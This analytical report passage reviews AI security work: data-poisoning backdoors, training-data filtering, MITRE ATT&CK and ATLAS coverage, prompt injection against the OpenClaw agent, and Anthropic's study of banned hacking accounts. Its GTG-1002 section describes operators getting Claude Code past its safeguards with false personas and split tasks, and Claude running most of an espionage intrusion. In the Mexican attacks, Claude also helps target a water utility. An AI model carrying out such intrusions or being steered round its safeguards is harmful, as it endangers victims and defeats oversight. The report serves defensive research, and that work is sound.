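They would have to read about 1.2 million to have a 95% chance. An automated filter can scan everything, but it has to catch most of the poisoned documents. If it caught 60% of 250, 100 would remain, and an attack with 100 failed in the experiment. If the attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96% to leave the same number.

These calculations extrapolate the result to larger datasets, and nobody knows whether it holds for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also a crude effect and would be fairly easy to spot in the data. However, Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Developers should therefore check fine-tuning data as carefully as the original training data, especially when outside contractors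 supply it.

Early checks are valuable here because late tests can easily miss a backdoor. Further training on clean data might still help. In a separate experiment, it gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. But it worked at varying speeds, and a developer that doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone.

### Capabilities that appear late

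The main objection to doing safety work earlier is that developers often can't see a danger until late. Ee and colleagues cite OpenAI's warning that fine-tuning GPT-4, or prompting it to reason step by step, could cause jumps in the same base model's capabilities. Outside developers can then add tools or combine the model with other systems, and a test halfway through training can't measure how well an agent will use software that nobody has connected to it yet.

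The experiments above support the objection. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during the first stage of training, while many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested what their models knew, not what an agent built on them could do, and the results changed in the open-book tests, which supplied the missing information.

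Mistakes in early decisions can also be hard to fix. If a developer discovers after training that its filter missed an important subject, it may have to retrain from scratch. If the filter removed too much, the model may be worse at legitimate biology. Monitoring after release can also catch some dangers the developer didn't anticipate, which filtering can't.

This is a good reason not to rely on early work alone, but not much of a reason to skip it, because missing knowledge can still slow down an attacker who has no good source for it, even if the model later gains tools. For models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues sensibly suggest filtering out sensitive knowledge before training, then giving trusted users access to it through a separate database.

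The best time for each kind of work depends on what the developer can still change later:

| Risk | Early work | Work after release |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous factual knowledge | Filter the data and test a model trained on them | Control what search tools and databases supply |
| Poisoned data | Record sources and screen every document | Investigate strange behaviour and check new training data |
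| Willingness to help with harmful requests | Set requirements for what the model must refuse | Keep attacking the safeguards and retraining the model |
| Agents with tools | Design permissions and logs | Retest with each new tool and monitor real use |
| Capabilities nobody predicted | Agree on who can stop the work | Repeat tests as users find new methods |

Most of the last column doesn't apply to models with public weights, so early work matters far more for them. The evidence for filtering is most useful for these models, but resisting 17 hours of fine-tuning isn't enough to make a very dangerous model safe to publish.

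### Have research and funding followed?

Ee and colleagues suggested three directions for the research in their fourth recommendation: curating training data, adapting the methods that fields such as aviation and self-driving cars use to specify requirements, and doing basic research on safer systems.

Research on training data has clearly grown. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit research group EleutherAI contributed to the 2025 experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues published theirs in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Developers seem to have changed their practice too. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are among those that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful material from training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how it judged success. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters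 work as well as the published ones.

Progress on requirements is less evident. These experiments show how to remove a subject from a model, but not how to write a requirement for a general-purpose model that engineers could check as they do for aircraft software.

Funding is harder to judge. Ee and colleagues named four US funders: the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services. They cited an estimate that 10–15% of the AI funding from the Foundation's computing directorate went to "trustworthy AI", and thought there was room for more. It isn't clear whether that share has risen. The acknowledgements in *Deep Ignorance* mention donated computing power, a fellowship and a British computing cluster, but none of the four US funders. That is only one project, but it fits the view of its lead author, Kyle O'Brien, who argues in an online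 post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that many simple ideas remain untested and that the field should put much more effort into safety research on pretraining.

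## How well do the MITRE databases cover attacks on frontier models?

The threat-based approach depends on MITRE's two databases, ATT&CK for attacks on ordinary computer systems and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. A frontier developer needs both, because stealing the model's weights may require breaking into the company's network, while making the model misbehave may require only a customer account.

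ATLAS has grown a great deal since 2023, mainly by adding attacks on AI agents. It still has little on the threats specific to companies that train frontier models. A developer also can't tell from either database how well its own defences work.

### The structure of ATT&CK

ATT&CK describes attacks at four levels. The example below comes from MITRE's record of Volt Typhoon, a China-based hacking group that targets critical infrastructure in the United States.

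| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's goal | Collection: gathering information worth stealing |
| Technique | A general method | Data Staged: putting the information in one place before taking it out |
| Sub-technique | A more specific version of the method | Local Data Staging: putting it on a computer the attacker has broken into |
| Procedure | What a particular attacker did | Volt Typhoon saved stolen files in a folder on the victim's own machine |

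According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, plus smaller sets for mobile devices and industrial equipment. It also includes a few new techniques that involve AI.

MITRE relies mostly on public reports of real attacks. Its Volt Typhoon entry, for example, cites a report by Microsoft, a government agency or another investigator for each procedure. This keeps speculation out of ATT&CK, but it also means that defenders usually can't look up an attack until it has happened and someone has noticed it and published the details.

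An older model, the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, treats an attack as seven steps in a fixed order: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. If attackers have to complete every step, a defender only needs to stop one. Suppose the defender has a 30% chance of stopping each step. The attack then succeeds with probability

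0.7^7 ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

But an attacker who can skip four of the steps succeeds with probability 0.7^3 ≈ 34%.

Unlike the steps of a kill chain, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an attacker can skip some or return to others. Ee and colleagues preferred ATT&CK for frontier AI partly because a kill chain's steps are too broad to match with specific defences, and partly because real attackers often depart from the chain. For example, a customer can attack a chatbot with a single message, without installing anything or breaking in.

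### Finding gaps and imitating attackers

MITRE created ATT&CK for exercises in which one team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them. An electricity company worried about Volt Typhoon could still use it this way:

1. Look up the techniques that the group has used.
2. Mark the ones that the company's detection rules ought to catch.
3. Imitate the techniques safely on the company's network and see which ones set off an alert.
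4. Write new rules, or collect more logs, for the ones that didn't.

For the second step, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes an open-source tool called DeTT&CT. A security team enters its logs and detection rules, and the tool produces a heat map of the techniques these cover. Vendors sell help with the third step. AttackIQ's *Response to CISA Advisory AA24-038A* (2024), for instance, announced a package that imitates Volt Typhoon. The group is a hard test because it uses administration tools already on the victim's computers, so its activity looks much like that of the victim's own staff.

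ATT&CK was popular well before anyone proposed using it for frontier AI. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 medium and large companies in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which 81% used it but only 57% found it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools. In the same survey, 45% said ATT&CK didn't work well with their security products, and 43% had trouble matching network events to its techniques.

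The survey is old and only measured opinions, but later research on the products themselves found similar problems.

### What does "coverage" measure?

Security vendors often advertise the share of ATT&CK techniques that their products cover. A product counts as covering a technique if at least one of its detection rules is labelled with that technique. A rule searches for signs of a particular behaviour, such as someone using a Windows tool to erase the computer's logs.

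Virkud, Inam and colleagues at the University of Illinois examined the rules of three commercial endpoint detection products, as of October 2022, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* The products covered between 48% and 55% of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. Two of them gave their rules risk scores, and their high-risk rules, which analysts are more likely to act on, covered only 25% and 26% of the techniques.

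A company that bought all three products would have had rules for 138 techniques, or 72%. When the researchers looked at why no product covered the other 53, they found no effective way to detect 21 of them, often because normal activity looks much the same. Some others take place outside the company's computers, as when an attacker studies its social media pages. Full coverage is a bad target because a vendor that wrote rules for such techniques would raise its score but mostly give its customers more false alarms.

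The labels are also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that at least two of the products had rules for. Vendors often labeled rules for the same threat with different techniques, and the researchers considered many of these labels equally valid. Two products might therefore catch the same attack but get credit for covering different techniques.

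Even a correctly labelled rule may catch only one version of a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who sets up a scheduled task on a Windows computer. The attacker could use the command line, use a scripting tool or edit the registry directly, and each method leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known methods and a company's rules catch two, Feffer would report coverage of 2/8, whereas a heat map would show the technique in green.

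Feffer, who works at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, also scores each rule on robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard the rule is for an attacker to avoid, and precision is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for one malicious file name may be very precise, but it isn't robust, because the attacker can rename the file.

This is a big improvement on counting labels, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has begun to apply it. Its *Blog Posts* include a case study on Volt Typhoon in which high coverage of the group's techniques hid gaps in the methods detected and in the quality of the detection rules.

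Companies may also run far fewer rules than their products offer. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports an analysis by the vendor CardinalOps of hundreds of monitoring systems in use. CardinalOps sells tools for improving coverage, so it benefits from a high count of missed techniques. Counting missed techniques also has the same weaknesses as counting covered ones.

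### What is in ATLAS?

ATLAS has the same levels as ATT&CK, along with mitigations and case studies. The July 2026 version of the database, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access and Exfiltration. The other two are specific to AI:

- **AI Model Access** covers ways of reaching a model, from using a product built on it to obtaining full knowledge of its internals.
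- **AI Attack Staging** covers preparation, such as poisoning the target model or training a substitute to practise on.

The rest of the database has grown quickly. The table combines counts from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and a third-party guide, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026).

| Version | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 15 |
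| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| February 2026 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

The number of techniques in the last row is probably a little low. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the same number for November 2025 and says MITRE made further additions in February.

Since September 2025 MITRE has also recorded the "maturity" of techniques, meaning how strong the evidence is that they work. There are three values:

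- **Feasible:** researchers have made the technique work in an academic or research setting.
- **Demonstrated:** someone has made it work in a realistic test, such as a red-team exercise.
- **Realized:** attackers have used it in a real incident.

ATLAS includes Feasible techniques, so a developer can prepare for some attacks before criminals try them. This makes ATLAS better suited than ATT&CK to a new technology.

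A technique's maturity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, though. MITRE classes the acquisition of public AI models and datasets as Realized. Attackers do this to prepare for other attacks, but thousands of people also do it with no bad intentions. A developer that addressed the Realized techniques first might spend time on this one while postponing a Feasible technique with much worse consequences.

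### An exposed AI agent, step by step

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks across a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. In January 2026, when it was still called ClawdBot, a security researcher found hundreds of its control panels exposed on the public internet. MITRE (2026) included the case in an investigation of attacks on OpenClaw and reported that the exposed panels led to stolen credentials and command execution.

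ATLAS breaks the case into ten steps under nine tactics, according to the copy on PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS case studies. The aims below follow MITRE's definitions of the tactics. The safeguards are suggestions for this example, not the mitigations MITRE attached to the case.

| Tactic | The attacker's aim | A safeguard that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find a target | Keep the control panel off the public internet |
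| Credential Access (two steps) | Get passwords and keys | Store them where the agent's control panel can't display them |
| Initial Access | Get into the system | Require a login for every connection |
| Discovery | Learn what the agent is connected to | Hide settings from users who don't need them |
| Execution | Run commands | Have a person approve risky actions |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain wider permissions | Run the agent without administrator rights |
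| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Keep logs on a separate machine |
| Exfiltration | Take information out | Limit and monitor outgoing data |
| Impact | Disrupt or tamper with the system | Keep backups and a way to disconnect the agent |

The record lists Credential Access as the second step, before Initial Access. One might expect the reverse order, so the sequence would be awkward to describe as a kill chain.

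Most of the safeguards are also ordinary. Keeping the panel off the internet or requiring a login would probably have prevented most of the damage, and any security team could have recommended both without knowing much about AI. The agent mainly made the consequences worse. MITRE notes in ATLAS that agents commonly have more permissions than a standard user account, which makes them valuable to an attacker.

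### The response to OpenClaw

MITRE mapped several OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS. The most common techniques were prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker gives the model malicious instructions, or indirect, where the attacker hides them in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

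Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques that attackers relied on "chokepoints". They are a sensible place for a defender to start. If an agent can't change its own configuration without a person's approval, for example, several different attacks may fail at the same point. But the sample is only a few incidents involving one product, and at least one was the work of a researcher rather than a criminal. The incidents also came from reports by the AI security community, so they may over-represent attacks that researchers find interesting.

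Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* reports that MITRE's investigation also identified seven techniques that were new to the database, all of which researchers or attackers had already used elsewhere. The OpenClaw community has drafted its own threat model based on ATLAS (OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*), which suggests that developers outside the large security companies find the categories usable.

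MITRE published its report on 9 February, 15 days after the date it gives for the exposed panels. That is fast compared with ATT&CK, which MITRE updates about twice a year. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now has monthly releases and a process for "rapid response" reports on major incidents. They say a joint project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies, many of them about agents and language models. The project has also started writing scripts that imitate attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots.

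### What happened to the 2023 proposals?

Ee and colleagues' fifth recommendation was to expand ATLAS and restructure its tactics around terms that machine-learning engineers use. They suggested adding tactics such as "Compromise Training Pipeline", which would cover tampering with the data or software used in training, and "Bypass Guardrails", which would cover getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

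MITRE has expanded ATLAS but hasn't restructured it in this way. Neither suggested tactic is among the 16 in the July 2026 version.

Some of the material appears under other headings. Model poisoning comes under AI Attack Staging, poisoned training data also appears in the description of Persistence, and training pipelines appear as a target under Lateral Movement. An engineer looking for every way to corrupt a training run therefore has to check several places.

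Persistence, which means keeping a foothold in a system, is a particularly odd fit. Ee and colleagues point out that the Twitter users who corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot arguably never needed a foothold. Someone who plants poisoned documents on public websites doesn't need one either.

Guardrails have a similar problem. The tactic with the closest name is Defense Evasion, but MITRE describes it mostly as avoiding AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors. Persuading a chatbot to break its own rules is a different activity, and one that frontier developers probably face much more often.

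Even so, MITRE had good reasons to keep the existing tactics. Security teams already know them, and the case for replacing them has weakened. Ee and colleagues argued that attacks on AI models needed much less preparation than a typical break-in, though they warned that this might change. The OpenClaw case, with its nine tactics, closely resembles a typical break-in. As more people attack agents instead of plain chatbots, ATT&CK's categories may fit better than they did in 2023.

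The best solution is probably to publish a second arrangement of ATLAS for machine-learning engineers and link it to the first, as Ee and colleagues also suggested. MITRE could do this fairly easily because the database is already machine-readable and MITRE labels techniques by the kind of system they apply to, such as generative or agentic AI. Keeping the two arrangements consistent would still take some work. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic was split in April 2026, but ATLAS still had it as a single tactic in July.

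### Theft, insiders and training environments

ATLAS outlines the basic steps of weight theft. Under Collection, an attacker searches places such as model repositories, and under Exfiltration, takes AI models or data out of the network. But these descriptions are meant for any organisation that uses AI, and a frontier developer needs more detail. For example, ATLAS's maturity values don't distinguish between amateurs and state hacking groups, as RAND's five security levels do.

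The name "Exfiltration" may also mislead developers, since not every method of copying a model removes files. Ee and colleagues suggested "Model Theft" or "Model Replication" instead, but MITRE has kept the original name.

Insiders are harder to fit into the matrix because much of it covers getting into a system and moving around inside it. An engineer who already has permission to read the weights can skip Initial Access, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, and simply copy the files. A developer that spread its detection rules evenly across the tactics would therefore have few that could catch her. Those few would also often raise false alarms, because copying weights between machines may be part of her job. Requiring a second person to approve each export would be more useful than most detection rules.

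Reinforcement learning adds another target, the scoring program, which an attacker could alter to teach the model to misbehave. ATLAS's description of AI Attack Staging mentions poisoning the target model but doesn't discuss scoring programs or training environments. A developer would have to list these threats itself, including, for example, a contractor who supplies a task with a hidden flaw. A database of attackers' techniques also won't help if a model finds a loophole in the scoring by itself, because there is no attacker.

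These gaps result partly from who contributes. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their part in the project, including banks, security companies, Microsoft and a hospital group, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most contributors probably know more about protecting AI products they use than about protecting a frontier model's training run.

Public evidence is also scarce. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot and publish the results, but outsiders can't easily practise stealing weights from a frontier developer. A developer might not notice a theft, and might not want to publish the details if it did. Leading developers could help by giving MITRE anonymised accounts of attempted thefts and tampering, even if MITRE could publish only a summary.

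### From a technique to a defence

MITRE deliberately doesn't rank the techniques in ATT&CK or ATLAS, because their importance depends on the organisation. This is reasonable, but it leaves a small security team with hundreds of entries and no obvious place to begin. Ee and colleagues report that many companies in the 2020 survey gave the lack of priorities as a reason for not using ATT&CK. A frontier developer could rank the techniques itself by combining the likelihood of each with the harm it could do. Weight theft would then be near the top, even if public examples are rare.

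Ee and colleagues also worried that techniques were only weakly linked to defences. The links in ATT&CK are now fairly detailed. The October 2026 version has 44 mitigations and 703 detection strategies for company networks, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has mapped the CIS Safeguards, a widely used list of security measures, to ATT&CK techniques. ATLAS has mitigations too, but a link between a mitigation and a technique shows only that the measure is relevant, not how many attacks it would stop.

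That is especially hard to measure for language models. Feffer can count the known ways to schedule a task in Windows, because the operating system offers a limited number of them. An attacker can phrase a prompt injection in practically unlimited ways, so there is no total to compare with. A developer can measure how many attacks in a test set its safeguards stop, but real attackers will try wording that isn't in the set.

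False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. Each day it produces 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

The developer could truthfully mark prompt injection as "covered", although its staff would have to read over 100 alerts to find one attack. It would learn more by recording, next to each technique, which attacks it tried, how many its safeguards caught and how many false alarms they produced.

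## Can a threat database describe attacks made with AI models?

People who use an AI model to break into computers mostly rely on methods that ATT&CK already describes. ATT&CK is much less useful for showing how much of the work the model did, which can matter more than the methods. Biological misuse and influence operations are even harder to put in a public database.

### The "effect on world" proposal

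In their sixth recommendation, Ee and colleagues called for a shared catalogue of "effect on world" attacks, which use a model rather than target one. In August 2023, ATLAS covered this kind of misuse with one broad technique, "System Misuse for External Effect".

They suggested taking the catalogue's tactics from research on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, influence campaigns and science that could help someone make a weapon. Each tactic would be divided into techniques. For a hacking campaign, these might include sending targeted phishing emails at scale, evading detection through self-modifying code, and using autonomous agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The evidence would come from real incidents and research on what is possible. Developers could use the catalogue when deciding whether to release a model, and potential victims could use it to prepare.

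Ee and colleagues also warned that such a catalogue could help attackers. They suggested sharing it only with a limited group, such as the members of the Frontier Model Forum, or borrowing from the way security researchers disclose software flaws. These researchers often tell the software's maker first and publish after a delay, to allow time for a patch. But a delay only helps if someone can fix the problem in the meantime, and Ee and colleagues thought some attacks using AI might be easy to carry out and hard to counter.

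### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Anthropic has since used ATT&CK to catalogue how hackers misuse its models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts for similar activity in that period, but the researchers chose these because there was enough detail about them to analyse.

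Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic summarized what the user of each account had done. The researchers then extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from these summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

They found 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. The next version of ATT&CK had 821 techniques and sub-techniques for company networks and mobile devices, so these accounts used more than half of what MITRE had catalogued.

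The word "actions" is easy to misread. The average is

13,873 ÷ 832 ≈ 16.7 per account,

and the median account used 16 different techniques. The researchers therefore probably counted each technique about once per account. Someone who asked for malware on one afternoon may look the same in these figures as someone who worked on it for a month.

### The AI Risk Enablement Score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three parts.

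| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, warning signs from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to enable the harm, and access through a programming interface or coding agent that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators |

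Claude, Anthropic's own model, grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and the way the user works with tools.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose a user with obvious malicious intent gets Claude to write working malware, but investigators find no victim. With invented scores of 28, 25 and 0, the two methods give

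28 + 25 + 0 = 53, and 28 × 25 × 0 = 0.

Adding makes sense for a company that wants to catch people before they hurt anyone, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the total doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It ranks cases for attention, so an account that scores 60 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30.

### What the accounts used Claude for

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a network.

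Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as good a sign of a high score. Other techniques especially common among the highest-scoring accounts, such as stealing stored passwords from a computer, also involved working inside a network.

Two measures that security teams often use to judge attackers, skill and range of techniques, correlated only weakly with the score here. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a well-resourced group five years ago, but 16 was the median in their sample.

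The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed. To explain the whole rise, though, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching these accounts relative to low-risk ones:

(56.1 ÷ 43.9) ÷ (33.5 ÷ 66.5) ≈ 2.5.

That would be a big improvement in six months. So some of the rise is probably real, unless Anthropic also changed how it selected or scored the accounts.

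### How far do the findings generalise?

The study covers only people Anthropic caught. It leaves out anyone who evaded the company's safeguards, used another company's model or ran an open model on their own computer. Skilled attackers are probably more likely to do each of these, so the weak link the study found between skill and risk may not hold for attackers in general.

Anthropic also sees only part of each attack. If a user asks for malware and then moves through the victim's network by hand, Claude's records will contain the malware but not the lateral movement. The 6.5% figure therefore doesn't mean few of these people got inside a network.

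Working from summaries adds another source of error, because a technique that the summary leaves out will be missing from the data, and a vague phrase could fit several techniques. Guru and colleagues don't report how often two people would have chosen the same label. This matters because the security vendors that Virkud and colleagues studied often disagreed about labels.

The link between lateral movement and high scores may also be partly circular, because an attacker moving through a real company's network has a visible victim, which adds points for impact. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, which barely changed the ranking, but they don't describe such a check for lateral movement.

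The researchers report that all 13,873 actions fitted ATT&CK. This is weaker evidence that ATT&CK is complete than it sounds, because they were looking for ATT&CK techniques.

Some evidence from other companies is now available. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, describes "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using AI agents designed for security testing. DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026) reported in November that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. So attackers are using AI after they break in as well as before, though Google's findings don't show how common this is.

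### GTG-1002

One attacker in Anthropic's study shows what a list of techniques can miss. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) notes that only some of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

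The group connected Claude Code to ordinary, openly available tools for testing security. MITRE reports that the operators split the attack into small tasks and gave the agents false personas, to get past Claude's safeguards. In one intrusion that Guru and colleagues describe, the work went roughly like this:

1. Claude scanned the target's public services.
2. It exploited a flaw in a web server to send commands into the internal network.
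3. It collected keys and passwords, and used them to reach other systems.
4. It gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records.
5. A person directed the final download.

Claude chose many of the intermediate steps itself, including what to examine next when it came across systems that the operators hadn't anticipated.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more, so anyone who ranked attackers by number of techniques would have overlooked it.

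The difference was in how the group carried out the techniques. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Claude executed 80 to 90% of the operation independently. If that figure referred to labour, and human time were the only limit on the group, the same operators could run between

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

times as many operations as before. The real gain was probably smaller, since people also have to choose targets and check the results. But even a threefold increase would matter to defenders, and it wouldn't add a single technique to the list.

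### Does ATT&CK need to change?

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing techniques, for behaviour such as an agent choosing its own targets or running a whole attack. In June 2026, they said Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the techniques unchanged. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&amp;CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE classifies behaviour, not tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. A stolen password leaves much the same trace in a company's logs whether a person or an agent uses it, so a defender with a good rule for detecting its use doesn't need a second one for AI.

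But the defender may need to respond faster. Suppose a security team takes four hours to investigate an alert. That's soon enough if the intruder needs a day to reach the important files, but too late if an AI agent gets there in 20 minutes, even though the company's coverage of ATT&CK is the same in both cases.

A sensible compromise would be to keep the techniques and record more about each campaign:

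| Feature | What MITRE could record |
|---|---|
| Speed | The time between first access and reaching a second machine |
| Scale | The number of targets for each human operator |
| Autonomy | The number of commands for each human instruction, and which decisions people kept for themselves |

Investigators can sometimes work out these figures. Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports, citing the security company Gambit Security, that more than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands, or roughly five per prompt. Gambit also attributed about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude, although Claude refused some requests.

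The order of events also matters. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a separate tool, Attack Flow, that turns the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence. An analyst could note at each step whether a person or a model selected it, which would probably be easier than redesigning ATT&CK.

### AI in version 20 of ATT&CK

Version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, includes a new campaign entry on the Mexican breach and what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks. Earlier versions already had several entries on attackers' use of AI.

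| Entry | Type | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | Sub-technique | Getting access to AI tools to support an attack |
| Query Public AI Services | Technique | Using AI services to research people and organisations to target |
| Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign | Campaign | GTG-1002's attacks |
| AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure | Campaign, new in version 20 | The attacks of December 2025 to February 2026 |

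Version 20 has only five more techniques for company networks than the April version, so the AI entries are still a small part of the database. It has no more tactics than before, so MITRE hasn't made orchestrating a whole attack a separate tactic.

The campaign entries preserve some of the missing information in their text. Under Account Discovery, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* describes how the attackers used Claude Code to search database tables for accounts with high privileges. An analyst who reads this description learns that an agent did the work, but that information is lost if a program only counts technique labels.

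Some of the AI techniques are also very hard for a victim to detect. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) says that much of this activity happens outside the target's view, and suggests looking for later stages of the attack instead. The AI company can see the prompts but may not know whether the attack worked, while the victim sees only the break-in, so neither can fill in a complete entry alone.

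Changes to the database also make it harder to compare years. In Anthropic's study, 84% of the accounts used techniques from Defense Evasion, more than from any other tactic. In April, MITRE split this tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. If Anthropic repeats the study with version 20, it will have to relabel the old data to tell whether attackers have changed their behaviour.

### From techniques to thresholds and safeguards

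A list of attack techniques isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model. The developer also has to work out which abilities would make attacks much more likely to succeed, and which safeguards those abilities require. A February 2026 report by the Frontier Model Forum discusses how cyber threat models, thresholds and mitigations are connected.

The most common form of misuse isn't necessarily the best place for a threshold. Take an invented criminal group that wants to disrupt a water supply. It has a 90% chance of writing suitable malware, an 80% chance of getting into the utility's office network, a 5% chance of moving from there to the equipment that controls the water, and an 80% chance of causing damage once it does. If it needs all four steps, its chance of success is

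0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

A model that made the malware perfect would raise the overall probability of success only to 3.2%, while one that raised the third step's probability from 5% to 50% would raise the overall probability to about 29%. The developer should therefore focus most on the third step, even though far more of the accounts in Anthropic's study were used to seek help with malware.

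The developer could then test the model by building a replica of a utility's network and measuring how often the model reaches the control equipment without expert help. If the model succeeds more often than an agreed limit, the developer would have to add safeguards before release and show that they work against people trying to get around them.

Part of the example has already happened. ITmedia's *Claudeが“司令塔”となってメキシコ公共機関をサイバー攻撃* reports an analysis of the Mexican attacks by Dragos, an industrial security company. The attackers had no advanced technical skills, but Claude identified one server at a water utility as a gateway to the control equipment and compiled a list of likely passwords for it. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers got through. It also found nothing new in the tools Claude wrote, but was more concerned about how quickly Claude adapted them.

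Anthropic has used its own study to choose safeguards. Guru and colleagues say the company expanded its detection of techniques associated with high scores, and is developing signals for agent behaviour that doesn't fit ATT&CK. Its most capable models also block some requests immediately, such as those for ransomware. Security professionals often need to do the same things as attackers, so Anthropic sends some riskier requests through a verification programme. The study doesn't include figures on how many attacks these measures have stopped.

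### Biological misuse

ATT&CK works because defenders have seen thousands of break-ins and can publish the details without telling attackers much they don't already know. A similar catalogue for biological weapons would have neither advantage. There are few public cases of people trying to make such weapons, and fewer still that involve AI, so the catalogue would have to rely mostly on what researchers think is possible, which ATLAS would classify as "Feasible".

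The main difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. An attacker would learn nothing from a tactic such as "obtain materials". A procedure explaining how someone got a particular material past a supplier's checks could be dangerous, but the supplier would need it to improve those checks. Unlike ATT&CK, a biological catalogue might also be the first place to list all the steps together.

The obvious solution is to publish the upper levels and restrict the lower ones. Developers could then use the same names for the same risks, while a small group of vetted experts held the details and used them to design tests. But outsiders couldn't check whether those tests covered the right things. For biology, that drawback is probably worth accepting, though the group should include people who don't work for AI companies.

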